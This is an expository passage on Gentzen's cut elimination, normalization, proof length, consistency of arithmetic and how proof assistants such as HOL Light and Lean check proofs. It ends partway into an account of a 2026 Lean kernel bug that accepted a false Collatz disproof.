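   ------------------------------------------ cut
              Γ, Π, Θ ⇒ Δ, Λ, Ξ

becomes

  Π ⇒ Λ, A     A, Γ ⇒ Δ, B
  ------------------------- cut
       Π, Γ ⇒ Λ, Δ, B               B, Θ ⇒ Ξ
       -------------------------------------- cut
                 Π, Γ, Θ ⇒ Λ, Δ, Ξ
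```

A few exchanges then restore the original order. The other connectives work similarly. For ∀x F(x), the left branch proves F(a) for an arbitrary a, and the right branch uses F(t) for a particular term t. We replace a with t throughout the left branch, which the variable condition permits, and cut on F(t).

### Why the procedure ends

The rewriting can make a derivation much bigger, so we need to prove that it stops. We measure each cut by its size, which is the number of connectives and quantifiers in the cut formula, and its height, which is the sum of the heights of the two derivations above it. We compare cuts by size first, and by height only if the sizes are equal.

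Moving a cut upwards reduces its height without changing its size. Replacing it with cuts on the parts of the formula reduces the size. In the implication case, we have to eliminate the upper cut on A before the lower cut on B, and the resulting derivation may be far taller than anything in the original. The induction still works because B is smaller than A → B. The height can increase only when the size decreases, which can happen only finitely often. Induction on the size, and within each size on the height, therefore eliminates the cut and all the cuts that replace it. We then do the same for the next cut further down.

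### Contraction and the mix rule

This argument has a gap. Suppose that the right premise of the cut comes from a contraction, which has merged two copies of C. The obvious remedy is to cut twice:

```
                Γ ⇒ Δ, C     C, C, Π ⇒ Λ
                ------------------------- cut
  Γ ⇒ Δ, C           C, Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ
  ---------------------------------- cut
          Γ, Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Δ, Λ
```

The upper cut has a smaller height than the original, so we can eliminate it. But the lower cut has the same formula as the original, and the derivation on its right is now the result of the first elimination. The formula is no smaller and the height may not have decreased, so the induction fails.

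Gentzen got around this by eliminating a slightly different rule, which he called mix:

```
   Γ ⇒ Δ        Π ⇒ Λ
  --------------------- mix
    Γ, Π* ⇒ Δ*, Λ
```

C must occur in both Δ and Π, and the asterisks mean that we delete every copy of C from each. Mix and cut are interchangeable, since a mix amounts to some contractions followed by a cut, and a cut amounts to a mix followed by some weakenings. A contraction of C above a mix is no longer a problem, because the mix deletes every copy of C anyway. We apply the mix one line higher, above the contraction, and the height goes down.

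Mix adds one case to the proof, in which the last rule introduces C = A ∧ B from A while the line above already contains another copy of A ∧ B. We first remove that copy with a mix one line higher, then cut on A.

Treating the assumptions as a set, in which a formula cannot occur twice, does not remove this case, because the set above the line may contain A ∧ B as well as A. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a one-page proof for LJ with sets that omits the case. Negri and von Plato, in *Cut elimination in sequent calculi with implicit contraction*, handle it, again by cutting on A ∧ B higher up before cutting on A. They conjecture that this was also Gentzen's original method in 1933. He remarked that he used mix "to make the proof easier", which suggests that he already had a harder proof, and his 1938 work on arithmetic contains a very similar construction.

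### Detours in natural deduction

Natural deduction has no cut rule, but detours do the same work, as when one combines A and B into A ∧ B only to extract A again. Gentzen also called a detour a "hillock", since the formula in the middle is more complex than those around it. The remedy for a conjunction is to keep the derivation of A and discard the rest. For an implication, it looks like this:

```
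            [A]
             ⋮                            ⋮
    ⋮        B                            A
    A     ------- →I                      ⋮
           A → B           becomes        B
   --------------- →E
          B
```

We put the derivation of A directly in place of the assumption used to derive B, instead of supplying A afterwards. If →I discharged five copies of A, we need five copies of that derivation.

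Removing all the detours is called normalization. Gentzen wrote out a proof by hand, about thirteen pages long in print, that it always succeeds in NJ. He gave it to Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, but left it out of his thesis once he had the cut-elimination theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernays apparently never realised what he had. Jan von Plato found the manuscript among Bernays's papers in Zurich in February 2005, forty years after Dag Prawitz published his own proof. In 1971 Prawitz also proved that removing the detours in any order gives the same normal derivation. The result of eliminating cuts, however, can depend on the order.

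### What follows from the theorem

In every rule except cut, each formula above the line is a formula below it or part of one, if F(t) counts as part of ∀x F(x) and ∃x F(x). A cut-free derivation therefore contains only the formulas in its last line and their parts. This is the subformula property, and most uses of the theorem depend on it.

Consistency is the quickest consequence of the theorem. Suppose that LK could derive both ⇒ A and ⇒ ¬A. From ⇒ A, the rule ¬L gives ¬A ⇒, and cutting this against ⇒ ¬A leaves the empty sequent. By the theorem, the empty sequent would have a cut-free derivation. But initial sequents are not empty, and every rule except cut has at least one formula in its lower sequent, so no such derivation exists. Nobody seriously doubted that pure logic was consistent, but Gentzen wanted to extend this kind of argument to arithmetic.

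The theorem also justifies the claim that an intuitionistic proof of "A or B" contains a proof of either A or B. The last step of a cut-free LJ derivation of ⇒ A ∨ B must be ∨R, for the same reasons as with ⇒ A ∨ ¬A, so the line above it is either ⇒ A or ⇒ B.

For formulas without quantifiers, Gentzen's method of listing and marking sequents decides provability because of the subformula property. Only subformulas of the goal can occur, so the list is finite once each formula is limited to three copies on a side. The limit is three, Negri and von Plato explain, because the rule →L adds a new copy of A → B to the lower sequent, and each of the two upper sequents may already contribute one. The formula (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A) has five subformulas, counting itself. Ignoring order, this allows 4⁵ = 1,024 different left sides in LJ and six right sides, since the right side holds at most one formula.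 The method therefore has to examine at most 6,144 sequents. For a formula with twenty subformulas, the limit is about 23 trillion. This decidability result was new for intuitionistic propositional logic, while truth tables already decided the classical case.

### Proof search without cut

A program that searches upwards from a goal benefits for the same reason. If cut were among the rules, the program would have to consider infinitely many possible lemmas at every line. Without cut, it only has to take apart the formulas it already has.

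The tableau method, which Evert Beth published in 1955, is a search of this kind in a different notation. One assumes that the goal is false, breaks the formulas into parts, splits the search into branches wherever there are alternatives, and closes any branch that contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, the goal is proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beth knew Ketonen's calculus from the late 1940s but does not seem to have remembered it as the origin of his own method.

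With quantifiers, the search may go on forever. Buss (1998), in *An Introduction to Proof Theory*, describes a search that lists all pairs of a formula and a term and tries them in turn, so that it never overlooks an instance. If the goal is valid, the search eventually stops with a cut-free derivation. If not, it either gets stuck or grows an infinite branch, and either way the branch describes a counterexample. This gives a second proof of cut elimination for LK, because anything derivable with cut is valid and the search finds a cut-free derivation of anything valid. However, this proof does not show how much longer the cut-free derivation is than the original.

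Some provers bring cuts back in a controlled form. In the ordinary rule for A ∨ B, one branch assumes A and the other assumes B. Both branches cover the case where A and B are both true, so the search examines that case twice. *Investigations into the Complexity* presents KE, a system that avoids this kind of redundancy. KE keeps cut but allows it only on subformulas of the theorem, so the number of possible cuts stays finite. In *Equal Rights for the Cut*, Finger and Gabbay study how to compute useful cuts on formulas that are not subformulas.

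### How much longer the proofs become

Even in propositional logic, removing cuts can make derivations much larger. Richard Statman found a series of tautologies whose tree-form derivations grow polynomially with cut but exponentially without it, as *A Subatomic Proof System for Decision Trees* (2021) recounts.

Quantifiers make the growth in derivation size much worse. Let the size s of a derivation be the number of its steps, not counting weakening, contraction and exchange. Buss shows how to remove all the cuts on the most deeply nested formulas at once, leaving a derivation of size at most 2^(2^s), which is about four billion for s = 5. Each further level of nesting takes another round, which starts from the new size and adds two more exponentials to the bound.

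This is only an upper bound, and most derivations grow far less. But no other method could avoid such growth in every case. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) credits Statman and Vladimir Orevkov with showing that the shortest cut-free proof can be longer than a proof with cuts by more than any fixed number of exponentials.

The examples behind such results use short proofs about very large numbers. Suppose that F(0) holds, and that F(x) implies F(x + 1) for every x. Getting to F(65,536) one step at a time takes 65,536 uses of the second assumption, and a cut-free derivation cannot do it with fewer. With lemmas, we can take bigger steps. Define

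F₁(x) = ∀y (F(y) → F(y + 2ˣ))

This formula means that we may jump ahead by 2ˣ from any number that has the property F. F₁(0) is the original assumption. F₁(x) implies F₁(x + 1), because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. So F₁ has the same two properties that we assumed for F, and we can define F₂ from F₁ in the same way, then F₃ from F₂, and so on. Since F(0) holds, F₁(x) implies F(2ˣ). Hence F₅(0) implies F₄(1), which implies F₃(2), then F₂(4), F₁(16) and finally F(65,536).

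A sixth level needs only a few more lines, and it reaches 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* presents a proof of this kind by the logician Robert Solovay, in which the number of lines is proportional to the number of exponentials, and attributes the compression to the nesting of quantifiers. *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck 2022) answers a message in which the logician Harvey Friedman estimates that the proof for a tower of eight 2s would take about ten pages of normal mathematical text, and writes that without cut it would not fit into the solar system.

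Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, used such an example to criticize logic textbooks that teach tableaux as the main method of proof. According to Aryal, Boolos's inference can be derived in a few pages with lemmas, but a cut-free derivation would not fit in the physical universe. Boolos objected that sustained ordinary reasoning is impossible where "we are unable to appeal to previously established conclusions".

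Lemmas do not always make a first-order proof short enough to write out. In 1987 Boolos published another example, which uses a function f where f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, and each further increase in the first argument repeats the previous operation. The conclusion to prove is that if 1 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then f(5, 5) has it. Heck reports that a derivation in a standard first-order system, even with lemmas, needs more symbols than a tower of sixty-four 2s. In second-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties, the proof takes a page or two. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) formalizes the short proof in the proof assistant Isabelle.

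### Lemmas in proof assistants

Proof assistants therefore let their users state as many lemmas as they like. In Lean, the command `have` proves an intermediate claim and makes it available to the rest of the proof, which is a cut. Aryal measured how much these cuts shorten proofs by computing the size of each proof with and without them. Without cuts, some proofs in Mathlib would become between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger. No computer could store proofs of that size, so his program stores each distinct piece once and counts how often it would occur.

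These are extreme cases. In Mathlib, 74% of the cuts are used only once, so they make a proof easier to follow but not shorter. Aryal counts a cut as saving space if (u − 1) · p > u + 1, where p is the size of the lemma's proof and u is the number of times the lemma is used. A lemma with a proof of size 10 saves space once it is used twice. His figures cover only claims stated inside a proof, not the named theorems that Mathlib's proofs use, so they understate how much the library relies on lemmas.

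He also compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Of the OpenAI proofs, 40% are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The AI-written proofs achieve only 31% of the shortening possible from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, while Mathlib's achieve 73%. Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, which generate long stretches of proof. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures are 55% and 86%. Mathlib is also unusually polished, because its contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them. These differences don't affect whether the AI-written proofs are correct.

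### Induction

Most proofs about programs use induction, as the proof about the sorting function did. In a sequent calculus for arithmetic, induction is an additional rule:

```
  F(a), Γ ⇒ Δ, F(a + 1)
  ---------------------- induction
    F(0), Γ ⇒ Δ, F(t)
```

If t is a definite number such as 3, we can replace the induction rule with cuts that lead from F(0) to F(1), F(2) and F(3). But if t is a variable, we do not know how many cuts to write, so a cut on the formula derived by induction may have to stay, and the subformula property then fails.

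To see why one would want such a cut, suppose we want to prove that 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ is less than 1 for every n. Induction on this statement fails, because a sum that is less than 1 may not stay less than 1 when we add the next term. Induction on the stronger statement that the sum equals 1 − 1/2ⁿ works, and the original claim follows. But the stronger statement is not part of the original claim, and in general there is no limit on how complex the formula F may have to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Gentzen gave up his plan to prove arithmetic consistent by normalizing its derivations, in early 1933.

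### The consistency of arithmetic

To prove arithmetic consistent in his later proofs, Gentzen only had to show that no derivation ends in the empty sequent, which is a weaker result than eliminating cuts from every derivation. In the 1938 version, he assumes that such a derivation exists. Rules for connectives and quantifiers leave a formula in the lower sequent, so the last part of the derivation can contain only structural rules, cuts and inductions. He replaces the inductions in this part with cuts. He then finds a cut whose formula comes from a right rule on one side and a left rule on the other, and simplifies it much as in pure logic. The result is another derivation of the empty sequent, to which the same procedure applies.

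The proof must show that this cannot go on forever. In pure logic, a pair of numbers was enough. For arithmetic, Gentzen used ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω · 2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is called ε₀. The pair (size, height) corresponds to the ordinal ω · size + height, so the termination argument for cut elimination already used ordinals below ω².

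Ordinals are useful here because every descending sequence of them ends. From ω, for instance, the first step down leads to some finite number n, and then at most n steps are left. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in arithmetic and showed that each simplification of a derivation of the empty sequent lowers its ordinal. If such a derivation existed, one could keep lowering its ordinal forever. This is impossible, so arithmetic is consistent.

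Bernays and Gödel discussed an earlier version of the proof on a voyage to Princeton in 1935 and mistakenly thought that it relied on the fan theorem, a principle of intuitionistic mathematics. Gentzen responded by rewriting the proof around ε₀. He could not use mix in the 1938 version because, as Negri and von Plato point out, one cannot always exchange the order of two mixes.

Gödel's second theorem implies that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gentzen's proof does not contradict this, because arithmetic can prove every part of his argument except the principle that there is no endless descent below ε₀. If it could prove that principle too, it could prove its own consistency. In 1943 Gentzen published a direct proof that arithmetic can state the principle but not prove it. Arithmetic can prove the corresponding principle for each ordinal below ε₀, by almost the same trick that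 led to F(65,536), with ω in place of 2. Every further power of ω requires a more complex formula, and a single proof contains only finitely many formulas, so no proof reaches ε₀.

Gentzen's consistency proof uses an assumption that arithmetic cannot prove, but this assumption is stronger than arithmetic's own induction in one respect and weaker in another. Ordinary arithmetic allows induction only along the counting numbers, but for formulas of any complexity, including those with many nested quantifiers over infinitely many numbers. Gentzen needs induction along a much longer series, but only for simple properties that one can check by calculation. His proof should therefore reassure someone who distrusts the nested quantifiers, provided they accept that one cannot count down forever from an ordinal below ε₀.

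## How a proof assistant checks a derivation

Checking a derivation takes no insight, but it can take an enormous number of steps. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* reports about 1.3 billion basic inferences in the main part of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. For a proof this long, people write instructions, about 450,000 lines in this case, and programs expand them into inferences. Those programs are long and have bugs, so a proof assistant needs a design that prevents their bugs from producing a false theorem.

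### Theorems as a protected data type

In the 1970s, the British computer scientist Robin Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, for a proof assistant called LCF. ML lets programmers define a data type whose values only certain functions can create. In LCF, "theorem" is such a type, and the functions that can create theorems implement the rules of the logic. These functions form the kernel, the part of the system that checks proofs. HOL, HOL Light and Isabelle have the same design.

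A kernel for "and" and "if … then" needs only six functions. A theorem here is a sequent with a set of assumptions on the left and one formula on the right:

```
assume A          returns  A ⇒ A
and_intro s t     turns    Γ ⇒ A  and  Δ ⇒ B        into  Γ, Δ ⇒ A ∧ B
and_left t        turns    Γ ⇒ A ∧ B                into  Γ ⇒ A
and_right t       turns    Γ ⇒ A ∧ B                into  Γ ⇒ B
discharge A t     turns    Γ ⇒ B                    into  (Γ without A) ⇒ A → B
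modus_ponens s t  turns    Γ ⇒ A → B  and  Δ ⇒ A    into  Γ, Δ ⇒ B
```

These are the rules of natural deduction, with the assumptions written out on every line. The proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A becomes a short program, shown here with the theorem that each line creates:

```
h = assume (A ∧ B)          A ∧ B ⇒ A ∧ B
b = and_right h             A ∧ B ⇒ B
a = and_left h              A ∧ B ⇒ A
c = and_intro b a           A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A
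discharge (A ∧ B) c         ⇒ (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A)
```

Calling `and_left` on a theorem that isn't a conjunction causes an error. Users can write functions of any length that call these six functions. A mistake in such a function may make it fail or prove a theorem the user didn't want, but every theorem it returns comes from the kernel and so has a derivation.

The system does not have to store the derivation, since the existence of the theorem shows there was one. This saves memory, but a second program cannot check the derivation unless the kernel also records its steps. The kernel's protection also ends with the session, so a theorem from one session is not a theorem in another. The Kepler proof needs about 23,000 inequalities, which took some 5,000 hours of computation spread over about 600 sessions of HOL Light. The final session assumes these inequalities as an axiom, after a separate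 routine has checked that the other sessions proved them. That routine is part of the trusted base, along with the kernel and the implementation of ML.

### Isabelle's frame for other logics

The kernel of HOL Light implements one logic, higher-order logic, which is classical logic with quantifiers over functions and properties as well as objects. Isabelle's kernel implements a small logic for writing down the rules of other logics. Its arrow ⟹ means that one may derive what follows from what precedes, and ⋀a means "for an arbitrary a". Some of Gentzen's rules then look like this:

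```
∧I    A ⟹ (B ⟹ A ∧ B)
∧E    A ∧ B ⟹ A
→I    (A ⟹ B) ⟹ (A → B)
∀I    (⋀a. F(a)) ⟹ ∀x F(x)
```

In →I, the inner ⟹ replaces the square brackets around a discharged assumption. In ∀I, ⋀a replaces the variable condition. The kernel enforces that condition in its rule for ⋀, so the logics written in the frame don't each need their own check. The frame's rules for ⟹ and ⋀ are Gentzen's introduction and elimination rules for → and ∀, so the frame is itself a natural deduction system, as are most of the logics people write in it.

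Isabelle/HOL adds the rules of higher-order logic to Isabelle's logical framework as axioms, and Isabelle/ZF adds those of set theory. A mistake in these axioms could make the resulting logic inconsistent even if the kernel has no bugs, so the axioms are also part of the trusted base.

### Proofs as programs

Rocq, Lean and Agda store a derivation as a program. A proof of A → B gives a way of turning any proof of A into a proof of B, so it is a function. In programming, a type describes what kind of value an expression has, such as "whole number" or "function from numbers to lists". If we treat each formula as the type of its proofs, the rules of natural deduction become rules for writing programs. Haskell Curry noticed this correspondence for implication in the 1930s, and William Howard extended it to the other connectives in 1969.

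| Natural deduction | Programming |
|---|---|
| Formula | Type |
| Derivation of the formula | Program of that type |
| Assumption | Variable |
| A → B | Functions from A to B |
| A ∧ B | Pairs of an A and a B |
| ∀x F(x) | Functions that return a value of type F(x) for each x |
| Introduction rule | Constructing a value |
| Elimination rule | Using a value |
| Removing a detour | One step of computation |

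The last row is the least obvious. As a program, a detour through A → B is `(fun x => b) a`, which defines a function and immediately applies it to `a`. Running the program replaces `x` with `a` throughout `b`, just as Gentzen's remedy replaces the assumption with the derivation of A. Similarly, taking the first component of the pair `⟨a, b⟩` gives `a` and discards `b`.

Under this correspondence, the kernel is a type checker. It confirms that the program has the type that the theorem states. Unlike a theorem in HOL Light, the program remains available afterwards, so anyone can recheck it with different software.

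### The swapped conjunction in Lean

In Lean, one can prove the familiar theorem with a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

`Prop` is the type of propositions, and `h` is a name for the assumption. Before the kernel sees the proof, a part of Lean called the elaborator fills in everything the writer left out:

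```
fun (A : Prop) (B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) =>
  And.intro B A (And.right A B h) (And.left A B h)
```

The proof uses three constants, which are the rules for "and":

```
And.intro : ∀ (a b : Prop), a → b → a ∧ b
And.left  : ∀ (a b : Prop), a ∧ b → a
And.right : ∀ (a b : Prop), a ∧ b → b
```

Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, describes how the kernel works, based on his own version of it written in Lean. Its main function infers the type of an expression from the types of its parts. For the swapped conjunction, it proceeds roughly as follows:

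1. It adds A and B to the list of known variables, with type `Prop`.
2. It confirms that A ∧ B is a proposition, and adds h with the type A ∧ B.
3. It puts A and B for a and b in the type of `And.right`, which gives A ∧ B → B. The argument h has the type A ∧ B, as required, so `And.right A B h` has the type B.
4. In the same way, `And.left A B h` has the type A.
5. It puts B for a and A for b in the type of `And.intro`, which gives B → A → B ∧ A. The two arguments have the types B and A, so the result has the type B ∧ A.
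6. It leaves the function and moves h, B and A back out of the list. The whole expression has the type ∀ (A B : Prop), A ∧ B → B ∧ A.
7. It compares this type with the statement of the theorem. They agree, so it accepts the proof.

If the two halves were in the wrong order, the kernel would stop at step 5, because `And.intro B A` requires a proof of B and would get a proof of A. After step 3, the kernel has in effect derived the sequent A ∧ B ⇒ B, where h names the assumption and `And.right A B h` records the derivation.

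### Computing in order to compare

The types in step 7 were identical, but the kernel often has to compute to check that two types agree. For example, Lean's proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is `rfl`, which proves that anything is equal to itself. To accept it, the kernel evaluates 2 + 2, which reduces the statement to 4 = 4. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the kernel can show that they match by such computation or by replacing defined names with their definitions. A single proof step can therefore involve a long calculation.

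Carneiro calls the worst-case amount of computation for this comparison "galactically large", so the kernel relies on shortcuts. For example, if both expressions apply the same defined function, it compares the arguments before it unfolds the definition. It also has 15 built-in functions on whole numbers, since it would otherwise have to represent a million as a million applications of "plus one". The kernel still sometimes fails to establish that two equal expressions are equal, and then rejects a correct proof. This is inconvenient but does not make the kernel unsound.

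### Goals and tactics

Most users do not write terms like `swap` directly. They start from the theorem and work backwards, using commands called tactics. This proof has four:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

While the user types, a window shows what remains to be proved. Leaving out the line that lists A and B, its contents are:

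```
at the start                         ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A
after intro h            h : A ∧ B   ⊢ B ∧ A
after apply And.intro    h : A ∧ B   ⊢ B
                         h : A ∧ B   ⊢ A
after exact h.right      h : A ∧ B   ⊢ A
after exact h.left       no goals
```

Each goal is a sequent, written with ⊢ instead of the arrow and with a name for each assumption. It always has exactly one formula on the right, much as in Gentzen's intuitionistic calculus LJ. A tactic is a rule read from its conclusion to its premises. `intro` is →R, and `apply And.intro` is ∧R, which turns one goal into two. `exact h.right` closes a goal by applying ∧E to the assumption `h`. The four lines follow the LJ derivation of the same theorem from the bottom up.

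Other tactics correspond to other rules. `cases h` splits an assumed conjunction `h` into its two halves, which corresponds to Ketonen's version of ∧L. To prove a disjunction, the user has to choose a side with `left` or `right`, which corresponds to ∨R. More powerful tactics search for a proof automatically and may produce thousands of inferences from one line.

In Lean, tactics gradually fill in a term. After the first line above, the term is `fun h => ?`, and after the second it is `fun h => And.intro ? ?`. In an LCF-style system, a tactic returns the new goals and a function that builds the theorem for the old goal from theorems for the new ones. In both designs the kernel checks only the result, so the check is the same whether a person or a language model chose the tactics.

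Leslie Lamport recommends a similar layout for proofs on paper, where each point has a current goal and a set of usable facts. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, he cites evidence that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors.

### What modern systems add to Gentzen's rules

Gentzen's rules cover the connectives and quantifiers. Lean's kernel has no special rules for "and", "or" or "there is", because users can define these themselves as inductive types. An inductive type is a list of the ways to construct its values. The natural numbers are the standard example:

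```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

The kernel uses this declaration to generate a function called a recursor. Given a proof of F(zero), and a function that turns any proof of F(n) into a proof of F(succ n), the recursor returns a proof of F(t) for every number t. This is the induction rule. If a type of data replaces F, the same recursor defines functions such as addition, by the equations a + 0 = a and a + succ n = succ (a + n). The declaration of "and" has a single constructor, `And.intro`, and its elimination rules follow from the recursor. The kernel thus puts into practice Gentzen's remark that introduction rules define a connective.

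Proof assistants must restrict recursion, because a definition like p := p would otherwise prove every proposition. Lean allows only recursion that it can reduce to recursors. Rocq lets users write recursive functions more freely, and its kernel checks that they terminate.

In these systems, types can also depend on values, so for each number n there can be a type of lists of length n. Types themselves have types, called universes. In Lean, `Prop` and `Nat` belong to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on without end. The hierarchy is necessary because a type of all types, itself included, leads to a contradiction, as Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972.

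Gentzen's theorem does not cover all of this. Induction and quantification over propositions both break the subformula property. For example, in the proposition ∀A : Prop, A → A, we can replace A with any proposition, including this one, so an instance can be longer than the original formula. In the proof of cut elimination, each cut is measured by the size of its formula, which need no longer decrease. It may still be possible to remove every detour, but this requires a different proof, such as the one Girard gave in 1971 for a system with quantifiers of this kind.

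### A proof in Lean that computes forever

In Lean, removing detours does not always end. In *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, Abel and Coquand (2019) constructed a proof that reduces to itself. It uses a function, `cast`, which turns a proof of A into a proof of B, given a proof that A = B. If A and B are already the same, `cast` returns its input without inspecting the proof of equality. Lean also has an axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, which implies that any two true propositions are equal.

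Write T for ∀A : Prop, A → A, and id for the function that returns its input. Define

```
δ : T → T     δ z    =  z (T → T) id z
ω : T         ω A a  =  cast δ from T → T to A
Ω : T         Ω      =  δ ω
```

In the second line, a is a proof of A, so A is true. T → T is true as well, so the two are equal and the cast is legitimate. Now we compute:

```
δ ω   becomes   ω (T → T) id ω
      becomes   (cast δ from T → T to T → T) ω
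      becomes   δ ω
```

The proposition T is trivially true, so this loop does not prove anything false, and Abel and Coquand note that it does not threaten consistency. But in a variant that Carneiro gives, Lean 4 never finishes comparing two ordinary numbers, so kernels need limits. Carneiro's own version of the kernel stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough to check all of Mathlib, and a proof that exceeds the limit fails. Abel and Coquand left open whether such a loop can occur without quantification over all propositions.

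The result also closes off Gentzen's route to consistency, which requires every derivation to have a normal form.

### Consistency relative to set theory

The alternative is to interpret the logic in set theory, which is fairly easy for higher-order logic. Each type becomes a non-empty set, and the type of functions from one type to another becomes the set of all functions between the corresponding sets. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves that every theorem is true under this interpretation, so higher-order logic is consistent if ZFC is.

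Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, proves that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is added. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the operations of set theory. ZFC cannot prove that any exist, because the sets below an inaccessible cardinal form a model of ZFC, and ZFC would then prove its own consistency. Each universe in a Lean proof requires another inaccessible cardinal, but a single proof uses only finitely many universes.

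A much weaker assumption would not be enough for Lean. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed that one can construct models of set theory inside this kind of type theory. The construction uses an inductive type in which a set consists of a type and a function that assigns a set to each element of that type. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) derives the consistency of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) in a type theory with excluded middle but not choice.

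*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean proves a statement about natural numbers or sets of natural numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals does. Someone who accepts those cardinals should therefore also accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The result also covers most claims about software, because a program's inputs and outputs can be encoded as numbers. Showing only that the two theories are equally consistent would not justify this trust, because equally consistent theories can prove different things. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but we would not trust the second theory.

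Carneiro's thesis is about Lean 3. Lean 4's kernel has extra features, such as a more general form of inductive type, and he writes that the earlier proof no longer applies directly. He also found an error in a lemma that the thesis uses to show that an expression has only one type, up to definitional equality. The consistency proof can avoid that claim, but a proof that the type checker works correctly needs some form of it. He still believes the claim and now lists it as a conjecture.

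### Axioms, `sorry` and compiled evaluation

Users can extend the logic by declaring an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's library declares three that most mathematics relies on. The first makes equivalent propositions equal, and the second makes related objects equal in a quotient, a construction that yields the integers and the real numbers, among others. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any type that has one. Lean Forward notes that choice implies the law of excluded middle. These axioms do not compute, so a classical proof of "A or B" need not show which one holds.

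The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. For `swap` and for the theorem that ¬¬P equals P, it reports:

```
'swap' does not depend on any axioms
'double_neg_elim' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Any other name in the list deserves attention, because Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example of a plausible axiom that is inconsistent with them. The axiom is that if a function works on lists with any type of element, applying it before changing each element gives the same result as applying it afterwards. This is plausible because such a function seems able only to rearrange, repeat or drop elements. But excluded middle allows us to define a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the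 list unchanged, so adding the axiom makes Lean inconsistent.

The placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof. It is convenient for unfinished work, but it relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the editor shows blue check marks next to a theorem even if one of its lemmas ends in `sorry`. The theorem's axiom report would still include `sorryAx`.

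Lean's `native_decide` tactic also adds to the trusted base. Because the kernel computes slowly, the tactic compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as proved. Lean's manual uses it to show that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Such a proof depends on the whole compiler and on any fast code that a library substitutes for a slower definition. If the fast code and the definition give different results on a single input, one can prove a false equation.

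Through version 4.28, the axiom report marked all such proofs with the same general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, as Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up*, the tactic adds a separate axiom stating the result of each calculation, so a reader can see exactly what the compiler contributed. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers, works the same way. It calls an external solver, which returns a certificate, and then runs compiled code to check it. An error in the solver does no harm as long as the compiled checking code is correct.

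Rocq has a similar arrangement for floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that most neural networks use. It treats their basic operations as axioms, which the command `Print Assumptions` lists. Rocq's fast evaluation methods run these operations on the processor itself and rely on it to follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic.

A clean axiom report is good evidence only if the author was honest. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean checks the file, and these programs can add a theorem without passing it to the kernel or change the notation so that a statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends stricter checks for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The report also can't reveal a bug in the kernel.

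## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

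On 25 July, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) reports that it contained no `sorry` and that Lean listed no axioms for it. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, whose *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for ⊥. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Kumar with discovering the bug.

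### The missing check

The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if one of its constructors uses the new type inside another type. A standard example is a tree whose branches form a list of trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
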